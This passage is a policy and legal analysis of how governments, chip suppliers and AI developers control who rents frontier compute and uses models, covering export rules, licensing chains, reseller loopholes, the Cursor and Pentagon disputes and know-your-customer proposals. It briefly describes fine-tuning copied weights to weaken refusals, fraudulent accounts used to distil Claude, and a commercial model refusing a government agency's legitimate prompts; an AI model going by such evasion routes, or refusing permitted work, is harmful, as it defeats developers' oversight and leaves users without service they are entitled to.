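Section 744.24 doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. If K moved its jobs from V's cluster to one in Texas, it could apparently rent 1,000 or even 100,000 H100s without the licence it needs abroad. It could also take the trained weights home more easily than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, because BIS has removed that rule's control on some model weights.

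This is a large gap if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training powerful models. A model trained in Texas is as useful to P as one trained in Malaysia. The rule might even send Chinese customers to American providers, because foreign providers would have to turn them away.

The exclusion is easier to justify if BIS is mainly worried about losing track of the chips. American authorities can search a building in Texas, question its staff and order the operator to hand over records, which they can't do directly in Malaysia. A domestic rental also gives the government a chance to cut off the customer later. These advantages only help if the operator or the government finds out what K is doing before K has finished.

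### Nvidia's own limit and the bill in Congress

A chip supplier can choose its customers, so it can restrict rentals even while BIS's authority over them is unsettled. Nvidia has reportedly refused to supply buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This limit works differently from BIS's 50% threshold, although the figure is the same.

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 H100s split equally across five sites and rents one whole site to a Chinese developer. Nvidia could still supply the company, because only 20% of its chips serve Chinese customers. But the developer would be the exclusive user of that site and would exceed the 12-million limit many times over. Suppose instead that five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 15% of another provider's only data centre. Nvidia's condition would exclude that provider, because 75% of its chips serve Chinese companies,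 but none of the five would be the primary user under BIS's reading of section 744.23.

Nvidia can also change its policy, make exceptions or misjudge a customer without breaking any law, provided it has the licences it needs. A sales condition makes it easy for Nvidia to refuse an obviously risky buyer, but outsiders have no right to check how the company applies it, and a competitor might not have a similar condition.

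The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), would give BIS firmer authority. A law that let BIS control remote access directly would not depend on a shipment or a change of use, so it could give the 90-day requirement a stronger legal basis and might also cover data centres in the United States. BIS would still have to decide which customers and how much computing power to cover.

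The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale reviewed the new rule. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless the Senate passes the bill and the president signs it by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and win another House vote, probably after the February deadline for existing rentals.

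## Sublicensed and resold access to models

K could benefit from frontier compute without renting chips by paying R for answers from L's model, which L trained on its 9,000 chips and which C also sells on its cloud platform. K would never hold the weights, but it would be using the cluster's most valuable product, possibly without L's knowledge.

### Four routes from the developer to the user

A developer can provide a copy of a model's weights, either by letting anyone download them, as with open-weight models, or by delivering a private copy to a single customer. The customer can then run the model on any suitable chips.

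A developer can also license another company to run the model and to grant sublicences. The licensee might build the model into its own products or permit other companies to use it, sometimes giving them a copy.

Hosting on a cloud platform is a narrower arrangement. The cloud company runs a copy of the model and sells access to it, but its customers only send requests and receive answers.

A reseller of API access sends its customers' requests to the model through its own account with the developer or a cloud platform, and does not hold the model's weights. Some resellers add little except billing, while others, such as makers of coding tools, build a product around the model.

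The table shows the usual position, which contracts can change.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sets the use policy | Who sees prompts and outputs | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Developer and user | Developer, through its licence | User | Nobody directly; the developer can go to court |
| Licence with a right to sublicense | Developer, licensee and any sublicensee with a copy | Developer sets the outer limits; licensee can add its own | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy for the user |
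| Hosting on a cloud platform | Developer and cloud company | Developer and cloud company | Cloud company; the developer only if their contract provides for it | Cloud company; the developer can ask it to act or withdraw the model |
| API access through a reseller | Developer, and the cloud company if it runs the model | Developer, any cloud company and the reseller | Reseller and whoever runs the model | Reseller; whoever runs the model can close the reseller's account |

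A developer that delivers weights may know exactly who received them but can't see what the recipient does with them, while one that sells through a reseller may be able to read every request without knowing who wrote it.

### What a licensee can pass on

A licensee normally can't grant others broader rights to a model than it has itself. Suppose L lets C run its model until 2030 for anything except weapons design, and lets C grant sublicences. C can let R run the model until 2028, but not until 2032, and it can't let R use the model for weapons design. If L's licence doesn't mention sublicences, C may be unable to grant any. American courts generally don't let the holder of a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence pass it on without the owner's consent.

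If a licensor ends a licence early, any sublicence granted under it will usually end too, unless the contracts protect the sublicensee. But in *VLM Holdings v Ravensworth* (2013), an English judge held that a sublicensee could keep using software after the main licence had ended, because the owner had authorised the sublicence.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it, whether or not these rules allow it. If R has a copy, it will work just as well after the sublicence expires. L could sue, but it would first have to find out that R was still using the model. R could also train the copy further to weaken any refusals L built into it.

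Legal protection for model weights is uncertain. Copyright normally requires a human author, but a training program sets a model's weights. Developers may therefore have to rely on contracts, which bind only the parties that agreed to them, and on trade-secret law, which offers little protection once the weights are public.

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted a copy online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but people who had never agreed to its licence already had the model.

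### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has much broader rights than a company that only hosts a model. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gives it rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These include models that OpenAI develops after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

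The agreement treats research separately. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. "Research" here includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use, but excludes model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft keeps its rights to those. It is unclear how these definitions apply to the weights of a model that OpenAI never plans to release. That could matter a great deal if OpenAI kept its most capable model for its own researchers.

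The agreement also allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do this before OpenAI declares AGI, the resulting models are subject to compute thresholds, which were significantly above the size of the systems used to train leading models in October 2025. The limit is unusual because it depends on how much compute Microsoft uses rather than on the model's purpose. OpenAI could enforce it only if it knew the size of Microsoft's training runs.

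In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive but kept its 2032 end date. According to the news site PPC Land, OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft. Two months earlier, while the licence was still exclusive, OpenAI had made Amazon's cloud division the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's announcement of the April amendment doesn't mention the earlier terms on research rights, the expert panel or compute thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether they still apply.

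Neither announcement mentions sublicensing. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on Azure, so it must have permission to let its customers use them. That permission doesn't necessarily allow it to give a customer a copy, or to let the customer authorise somebody else to run one. Microsoft also rents some of its capacity from neoclouds. If it ran an OpenAI model on a neocloud's servers, the neocloud would physically possess the machines holding the weights but have no right to use the model.

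OpenAI can't stop Microsoft from using its models as easily as it can close a customer's account. Microsoft has rights in the weights and the code needed to run them, and it has its own data centres. If the companies had a dispute, OpenAI might delay delivering a new model, but Microsoft could probably keep running the ones it already had.

### Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms

A customer that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform accepts Amazon's terms for the account and cloud service and Anthropic's terms for the model, including Anthropic's usage policy. Google's Vertex AI platform works in much the same way.

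Enforcement falls mainly to the cloud company. Amazon runs models on Bedrock in accounts that the models' developers can't enter, and it promises in its documentation not to share customers' prompts or outputs with those developers. So Anthropic writes the rules for using Claude, but Amazon has the information needed to find out whether a customer is breaking them. Amazon can run automated checks, ask the customer for an explanation and suspend the customer's access.

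Anthropic could ask Amazon to act against a customer it suspected of abuse, although Anthropic might never see the evidence. It could also threaten to withdraw Claude from the platform, but withdrawal would hurt every Claude customer there and cost Anthropic revenue. The threat is more credible against a platform that ignores widespread abuse than in a dispute over one account.

Some controls remain with the developer because they are part of the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. A cloud company can unblock an account on its own, but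 it may need the developer's help to change what the model refuses.

### Who owns the customer

Anthropic's terms had long barred use of its services in unsupported regions, including China, but companies from these regions got around the ban by using subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to any organisation subject to control from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

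Anthropic gave two main reasons for the policy. Governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may be unable to resist. A company could also use Claude's outputs to train a competing model, a technique called distillation. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the policy the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. The Decoder reports that the policy reaches beyond Anthropic's direct customers and could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

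Whether K passes an ownership test can depend on the test's exact wording. P owns exactly half of H, which is enough for BIS's suspended ownership rule but falls short of the "more than 50%" in Anthropic's policy. If that policy applied to L's model and counted H's stake in K only when P had a majority of H, K would pass the percentage test. But the percentage is only one example of control under the policy, so L could still refuse K because of P's influence over it. A private supplier can usually refuse a doubtful customer without proving who owns it, but it has to know that the customer exists, which is difficult when the customer comes through a reseller.

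Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, partly through commercial services that resold access. The average of about 670 exchanges per account would hardly stand out for an ordinary business customer. Anthropic responded by improving its detection of coordinated activity, tightening verification for some kinds of account, and sharing information with other developers and cloud companies.

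These figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the developers it accused. Even so, the figures show why keeping the weights private only partly protects a developer. Closing an account stops further requests, but the customer can still train on the answers it has already received.

### Cursor after SpaceX bought it

A customer can also become unacceptable to its supplier because another company buys it. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy the company for $60 billion, and completed the purchase in mid-August. SpaceX already owned xAI, an OpenAI competitor, and said it had been training a model with Cursor for several months, according to Fortune (2026).

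OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract on 12 November, 76 days later, which was the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the models it had but receive no new ones. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It doesn't accuse Cursor of any violation.

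The cut-off would not have been complete. The research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. They would have become direct customers of OpenAI, which could then have identified each account and enforced its terms against it. But if their requests still passed through Cursor's servers, SpaceX might have been able to collect the outputs.

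OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November instead of cutting it off, and set no new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal expands access to OpenAI's GPT-6 models and strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company published the price or the text of these protections.

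OpenAI's stated concern may have been sincere. A company that resells a competitor's model while training its own could benefit from the competitor's outputs, and the new agreement covers outputs. But SpaceX still owned the product in December, so ownership alone can't have ruled out an agreement. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to leave and to stay. IDC argued that withdrawing from Cursor would help OpenAI's own coding product, Codex. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its share offering, though OpenAI hasn't explained its reversal.

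The right to cancel seems to have been useful even though OpenAI never used it to stop service, because it gave OpenAI a chance to renegotiate with an owner it hadn't chosen. Without that right, OpenAI might have had to prove a breach or wait for the contract to expire. Anthropic's ownership limit, by contrast, applies throughout the relationship and depends on where the owners are headquartered, not on whether they are new.

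### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, concerns whether a supplier's limits should bind a government customer and its contractors. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also supplied the department with products that contained Claude or that they had made using it.

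The partners had agreed to a special usage policy. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means or see directly how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

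In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new clause allowing it, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". It did so because licensees can't grant rights they don't have. If a contractor's own licence prohibits using Claude for autonomous weapons, the contractor can't permit the department to use it for them. The department therefore needed either new terms from Claude's developer or a different supplier.

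Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the department made military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department argued that private companies shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never have such a veto. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement by a group that supported the government in court, adds that a supplier's ability to withhold or change critical technology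 creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made the argument about contractors most directly in an interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, although many of the department's suppliers develop weapons. These restrictions are broader than the two limits at the centre of the negotiations. He may have been thinking of contractors that used the commercial version of Claude, which had a stricter policy.

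On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations let the Department of War exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts and subcontracts. He had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it.

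Two federal courts then reached different results on largely the same facts. On 27 August the district court in California struck down one designation. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the relevant law required a risk of sabotage by an adversary. By then, the government had conceded that Anthropic had no secret access to deployed models.

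On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this second law covers manipulation by "any person" and that the court did not require a hostile motive. The majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not access the model afterwards. It also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

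The majority reasonably argued that a developer can influence a model's behaviour long after it loses access to the weights, because every copy keeps the refusals it was trained to make. But this influence is weaker than the power to switch a model off or issue new instructions, since a developer can't use past training to respond to an operation it has just learned about. Much the same influence exists in any model with trained refusals, so it is a poor reason to single out one supplier. Both courts would have allowed the department to buy elsewhere, and Anthropic's refusal to change its contract was a better reason to do so.

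The appeals court ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, according to Mondaq, contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Such an order could reach a subcontractor that has never dealt with Anthropic but uses Claude through someone else's software.

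### The export restriction of June 2026

The US government also temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A temporary restriction works better for hosted models than for models whose weights have been copied. A developer or cloud company can block foreign accounts within hours and reopen them when the restriction ends. If a foreign customer already has the weights, the government can forbid further deliveries but can't switch off the copy. Foreign customers can still get around a block on a hosted model if they use an American reseller, which might look like a domestic account to the company that runs the model.

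The legal basis for export controls is also clearer for model weights than for API access. Sending weights abroad resembles an ordinary export of software, whereas an API customer receives only the model's outputs. BIS's older advice on software used over a network suggests that providing such access is not an export.

### L's model, sold by C and resold by R

Suppose a customer buys access to a developer's model from a reseller, and the developer wants to stop this because of another party's stake. The developer's options depend on where the reseller gets the model.

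| How R gets L's model | What L can see | How L could stop K |
|---|---|---|
| An account with L's own API | R's requests, probably without K's name | Ask R to drop K, or close R's account |
| An account on C's platform | Only what C reports | Ask C to put pressure on R |
| A copy of the weights, under a sublicence from C | Nothing | Go to court, or ask C to shut down the chips that run the copy |

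If a reseller uses a cloud provider's platform, the cloud provider holds a copy of the weights and can see the requests, but only the reseller knows which of its customers they come from. The model's developer has no contract with the reseller unless the developer's terms bind the cloud provider's customers directly, as Anthropic's do on Bedrock. Otherwise, the developer's contract with the cloud provider would have to require it to impose the developer's use policy and ownership limit on the reseller, and to make the reseller impose them on its own customers. If the cloud provider left the ownership limit out of its contract with the reseller, the reseller could sell to a company the limit excludes without breaking any promise.

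C might also be reluctant to press R, because it would lose R's payments for the model, and R also rents 7,000 chips from C. C's 30% stake in L gives it some reason to protect L's model, but R's business may be worth more to C in any given year than preventing the harm that one doubtful customer does to L.

The same gap can arise when a company changes owners. Suppose P bought R. If L's contract with C let L cancel after a change in C's ownership, L could not use that clause, because C's owners would be the same. C's contract with R would need its own change-of-control clause, and C would decide whether to use it. OpenAI could respond to Cursor's sale because it had a contract directly with Cursor.

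L would be worst off if R received a copy of the weights. R could pass a copy to K, which already rents 1,000 H100s and could probably run many copies of the model on them. K's requests would then never pass through L's API or C's model platform. C operates the chips, so it could still shut down R's account or the servers K uses. But K's use of the model would look to C like any other job on R's account, and L would have to persuade C to inspect it.

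## What disclosure rules reveal about the user

L can't ask C to inspect R's chips until it suspects that somebody like K is using them. A disclosure rule could give K's name to a regulator, or to the public, much earlier. Companies already report a good deal about frontier compute, but investors mostly get financial figures, AI regulators get safety plans and export officials get shipment details. A report will name the party directing the use only if the filing company knows who that is and must disclose it.

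### Large customers in company accounts

American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. The company must give the amount, but it can call the customer "Customer A". Customers under common control count as one.

Suppose C is listed in New York and has revenue of $1 billion a year. At $2 per chip-hour, L pays C $158 million a year and R pays it $123 million, so each accounts for more than 10% of C's revenue. If C's revenue were $10 billion, neither would reach 10%. K pays R, so K would not appear in C's accounts even if it used all 7,000 of R's chips.

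Suppliers differ in how much they choose to disclose about their customers. When CoreWeave listed in March 2025, its prospectus named Microsoft as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue. But Microsoft reportedly used some of the computing capacity it rented from CoreWeave to meet OpenAI's needs, so the named customer could be different from the user. In June 2025 Oracle told investors that a single cloud contract would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year. It didn't name the customer, which the press later identified as OpenAI. Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers provided 39% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia's direct customers often resell the chips, so naming them might not identify the users.

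A contract usually reveals more than a revenue figure does. Listed American companies must file contracts outside the ordinary course of business, as well as ordinary contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX relied on this rule to keep its agreements with Anthropic private. A company that does file a contract can redact terms that are immaterial to investors and treated as confidential. C might reasonably consider its right to inspect L's jobs immaterial to investors, even though that right would help show who controls the chips.

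Filings by users can be more helpful than filings by suppliers, because the company that directs the chips does the reporting. Anthropic's prospectus lists its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft by name. Hong Kong prospectuses usually show how much a company buys from its five largest suppliers, but often identify them only by labels such as "Supplier A". The Chinese developers Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

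Securities filings are public, and companies face penalties for misleading investors, so the filings are fairly reliable. But L, R and K could all be private companies that file nothing.

### Who reports under frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The rule applies regardless of who owns the chips, so if L trains such a model on C's chips, L has to report and C doesn't.

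L's 9,000 chips would take about 325 days to perform 10^26 operations if each ran at 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit rate. K's 1,000 chips would take eight years at the same rate. The law would therefore cover L only if L spent most of a year on one model, and is very unlikely to cover K.

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue "together with affiliates" exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The statute doesn't define control. Suppose L earns $200 million a year and C earns $1 billion. If C controls L, L is a large developer and must publish a safety framework, but L is exempt if C's non-voting 30% stake falls short of control. The definition of an affiliate can therefore change what L must publish about its safety work,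 but it doesn't require L to publish a list of its affiliates.

Large developers publish their frameworks, and all frontier developers publish a report with each new frontier model. Reports of serious incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of these documents has to identify the cloud company or the owner of the chips.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026 it follows SB 53 closely, but it also requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement seems to cover a developer's name, addresses and larger owners. If so, L would have to disclose C as a shareholder, but not as the company that runs its chips. Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers, and a lease would give L's landlord no reason to report in L's place.

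The EU AI Act places its main duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name or trademark. If company L trains a model on rented chips and sells it in Europe, L is the provider. If company P pays company K to train a model and then sells it there under P's name, P is the provider, even if it never used the chips itself.

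A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. L's chips could do that much computing in 33 days and K's in about ten months. The Commission publishes a list of such models, and its AI Office can ask the provider for the amount of computing, the training time and the energy used. But if K trained a model and gave the weights to P for use only inside China, neither company would have put it on the European market, and the Commission might never learn of it.

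### Remote users in a chip licence

Under a US licence policy of January 2026, exporters applying to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau must list certain intended remote users of rented infrastructure (Federal Register, 2026). The list covers users that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The exporter gets this list from the company receiving the chips or from anyone else in the deal who knows the users. Under the same policy, BIS considers these applications case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse them.

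The exporter must also describe how the recipient checks its customers. A recipient that rents out the chips must not transfer model weights trained on them to an end user not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. It also must not give certain restricted parties, including companies on the Entity List, remote access to anything trained on the chips.

If V's cluster were in China and needed such a licence, K would belong on the list because its ultimate parent may be P. But the list covers users the recipient already intends to serve, so K wouldn't be on it if R signed K up a year after the application. The condition on weights might still bring K to BIS's attention, because K would need approval to take a trained model away. A company that only sent questions to a model through an API would probably not count as a user of infrastructure.

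The policy also covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau, and BIS expected it to produce about 100 extra applications a year. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for a company elsewhere with a Chinese parent, so an exporter has little reason to apply and BIS may get no list. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so L couldn't use them to find out who else was in its data centre.

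Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or tranship American AI chips. It also plans to require disclosure of chip imports and power use, presumably by importers and data-centre operators. Officials could compare the two figures. V's 16,000 H100s should draw about 22 megawatts at full load. If a site had imported that many chips but drew only 5 megawatts, some of them might be idle, in storage or in another country. But neither figure would show who the tenants are, because K's jobs use the same power as anyone else's.

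### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The most detailed American attempt to identify remote users is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on 29 January 2024. It combined two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators arrived. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 extended the requirement to foreign resellers and added reports on the training of large AI models.

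Every American provider of IaaS would have needed a written customer identification programme. Under it, the provider would have collected each applicant's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer or any of its beneficial owners was foreign, the provider would have had to verify their identities, using any method that gave it a reasonable belief about who they were. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

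The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or who exercises substantial control over it. P owns exactly 25% of K, so anyone who controlled P would qualify. But companies don't count as beneficial owners, so if P had thousands of small shareholders and no dominant one, R might be able to complete its checks on K without recording P's name.

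The part on resellers suited a chain like this one better. Suppose C is American and R is foreign. C could have supplied R only if R ran its own identification programme, so R would have had to identify K. C would have sent the department a yearly certification of R's programme, and a copy of it within ten days of a request. If C learned that R wasn't following the programme and had not fixed the problem, C would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

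The department would not normally have received K's name, though, because the yearly forms did not list every customer. They described procedures, listed foreign resellers and gave the number of customers who could not be verified. K's identity would have stayed in R's files unless an investigator who already suspected R asked for them.

Only a large training run would have triggered a report about a particular customer. A provider would have had 15 days to report once it knew that a transaction by or for a foreign person could result in a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have reported to its American supplier, which would have passed the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report would have identified the customer and its ultimate beneficial owners, and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the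 type of chip. It would also have described any thefts in the past four years and how the customer protected its model weights.

Worked examples in the proposal show that the duty to report would have depended on the arrangement between the companies. An American company that invested in a foreign developer, partly with computing credits, would have had to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits for a model covered by the proposal. A training run that began below the limit could have become reportable if the developer changed its plans. If an American company trained a model for a foreign client in a building it did not own, the company would have had to report the run and the building's owner would not.

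The Bureau of Industry and Security postponed setting the technical limit. Biden's order had set a provisional limit of 10^26 operations, the same as in SB 53, and K would be very unlikely to reach it.

If a provider had a good programme for detecting abuse, the department could also have exempted it from the identification rules, though not from the training reports. If C had obtained an exemption covering R, perhaps nobody would have recorded who owned K.

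The proposal's status is unclear. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports and checks by foreign resellers. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the basic identification requirement still had a presidential order behind it. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated listing, showed no matching final rule in February 2026, which is weak evidence that BIS never finalized the proposal. BIS may have withdrawn it or left it alone. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that American cloud companies must follow it.

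### A scheme for the largest users only

Banks have long had to know their customers, and Trump's 2021 order extended the idea to cloud companies. Egan and Heim adapted it to frontier AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), shortly before Biden's order. They credit Microsoft and other researchers with similar suggestions.

Their scheme would exempt most cloud customers, applying only once a customer's total computing reached roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of that year. The government would revise this threshold as training methods improved. Providers already record chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations. They could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, complete the checks before the customer reached it, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing.

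For customers above the limit, a provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and check them against government registers. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was subletting any of it. It would then watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose, and report customers that fit a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern.

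The question about subletting could reveal K even though K is a small user. K alone would need about 20 months to match the computing used for GPT-4, but R's 7,000 chips would need about three months, so C would soon have to check R and ask who else was using the chips. R's total across many customers would not have triggered a 2024 training report, because those reports counted the operations used to train a single model.

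Egan and Heim wanted these checks to support narrow restrictions. They recommended requiring a licence for providers to supply above-limit computing to companies on the Entity List, and opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. A provider can suspend a remote user at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. They also warned that a ban could push Chinese firms towards other suppliers. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is stricter, since it requires a licence for much smaller amounts of computing and for companies that are not on any list.

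California's legislature passed another version in 2024 as part of SB 1047. Before renting a customer enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, operators of very large clusters would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose. They would also have needed the ability to shut down that customer's use of the cluster. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left these requirements out. V's cluster would have been too small anyway, since the bill covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate.

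### Cost, secrecy and customers who leave

The case for disclosure is that a government can't decide whether to restrict a particular user without knowing that the user exists. Otherwise it can only restrict everyone or nobody. The objections are mostly about who would have to report and how much.

BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies resold cloud services. The low estimate assumed 25 providers with 100 new foreign accounts each, and the high estimate assumed 1,837 providers with 1,000 each. BIS allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time for each account, or about $39.

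Twenty minutes may be enough to check a person with a passport and a credit card, but nobody could trace K through H to P that quickly. The revenue from a large rental can easily cover a better check. A hundred hours of a lawyer's time would cost $15,700 at the $157 an hour that BIS assumed. K's chips bring in about $17.5 million a year at $2 an hour, so the check would cost less than 0.1% of that. Cost is a much stronger objection for a company with a million small customers, which would spend $39 million a year on new accounts even at BIS's optimistic rate.

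Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because only a handful of customers would reach the limit they proposed. That was reasonable in 2023, but many more developers can now afford to repeat GPT-4's training run. The government would have to keep raising the limit or accept a growing number of checks.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem than cost. A competitor that knew the size and dates of a training run could estimate when to expect a new model and how capable it might be. Reporting these details confidentially to a regulator would help, but the 2024 proposal would have required the cloud company to file the report. A foreign developer renting from a rival, as Anthropic rents from SpaceX, would have had to give the rival these details or let it estimate them. It would be safer for the cloud company to report the customer and the number of chips, and for the developer to send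 any details of the run straight to the regulator.

The same objection applies to R's customer list, since C might poach the customers on it. R could report K to the government without telling C, though C would then have to trust that R had done so.

i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that the proposal had fatal flaws. It expected harm to a wide range of companies, to users around the world who value the security of sensitive information, and ultimately to American national security. The breadth of the proposal supports part of this complaint. Its definition of IaaS included free trials, proxy services and the networks that deliver web pages, so a foreign student trying out a small server would have had to prove who she was.

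A compute threshold exempts most of these people from the rule. Egan and Heim's scheme would also use billing records and how a customer's chips are connected, without access to the customer's code or data. It would still collect the home addresses and dates of birth of large customers' owners, and those records would be a tempting target for thieves. BIS chose not to collect national identity numbers because it considered doing so burdensome and unnecessary.

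Some critics doubted that identification would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but warned that deficiencies in the measures would make them ineffective. Others had told the department in 2021 that malicious users were clever enough to get around identity checks. This argument is strong for a $50 server that a hacker needs for one night, but weaker for 1,000 connected chips, because renting those normally requires negotiating with a sales team, signing a contract and paying millions of dollars, which is harder to do under a stolen name.

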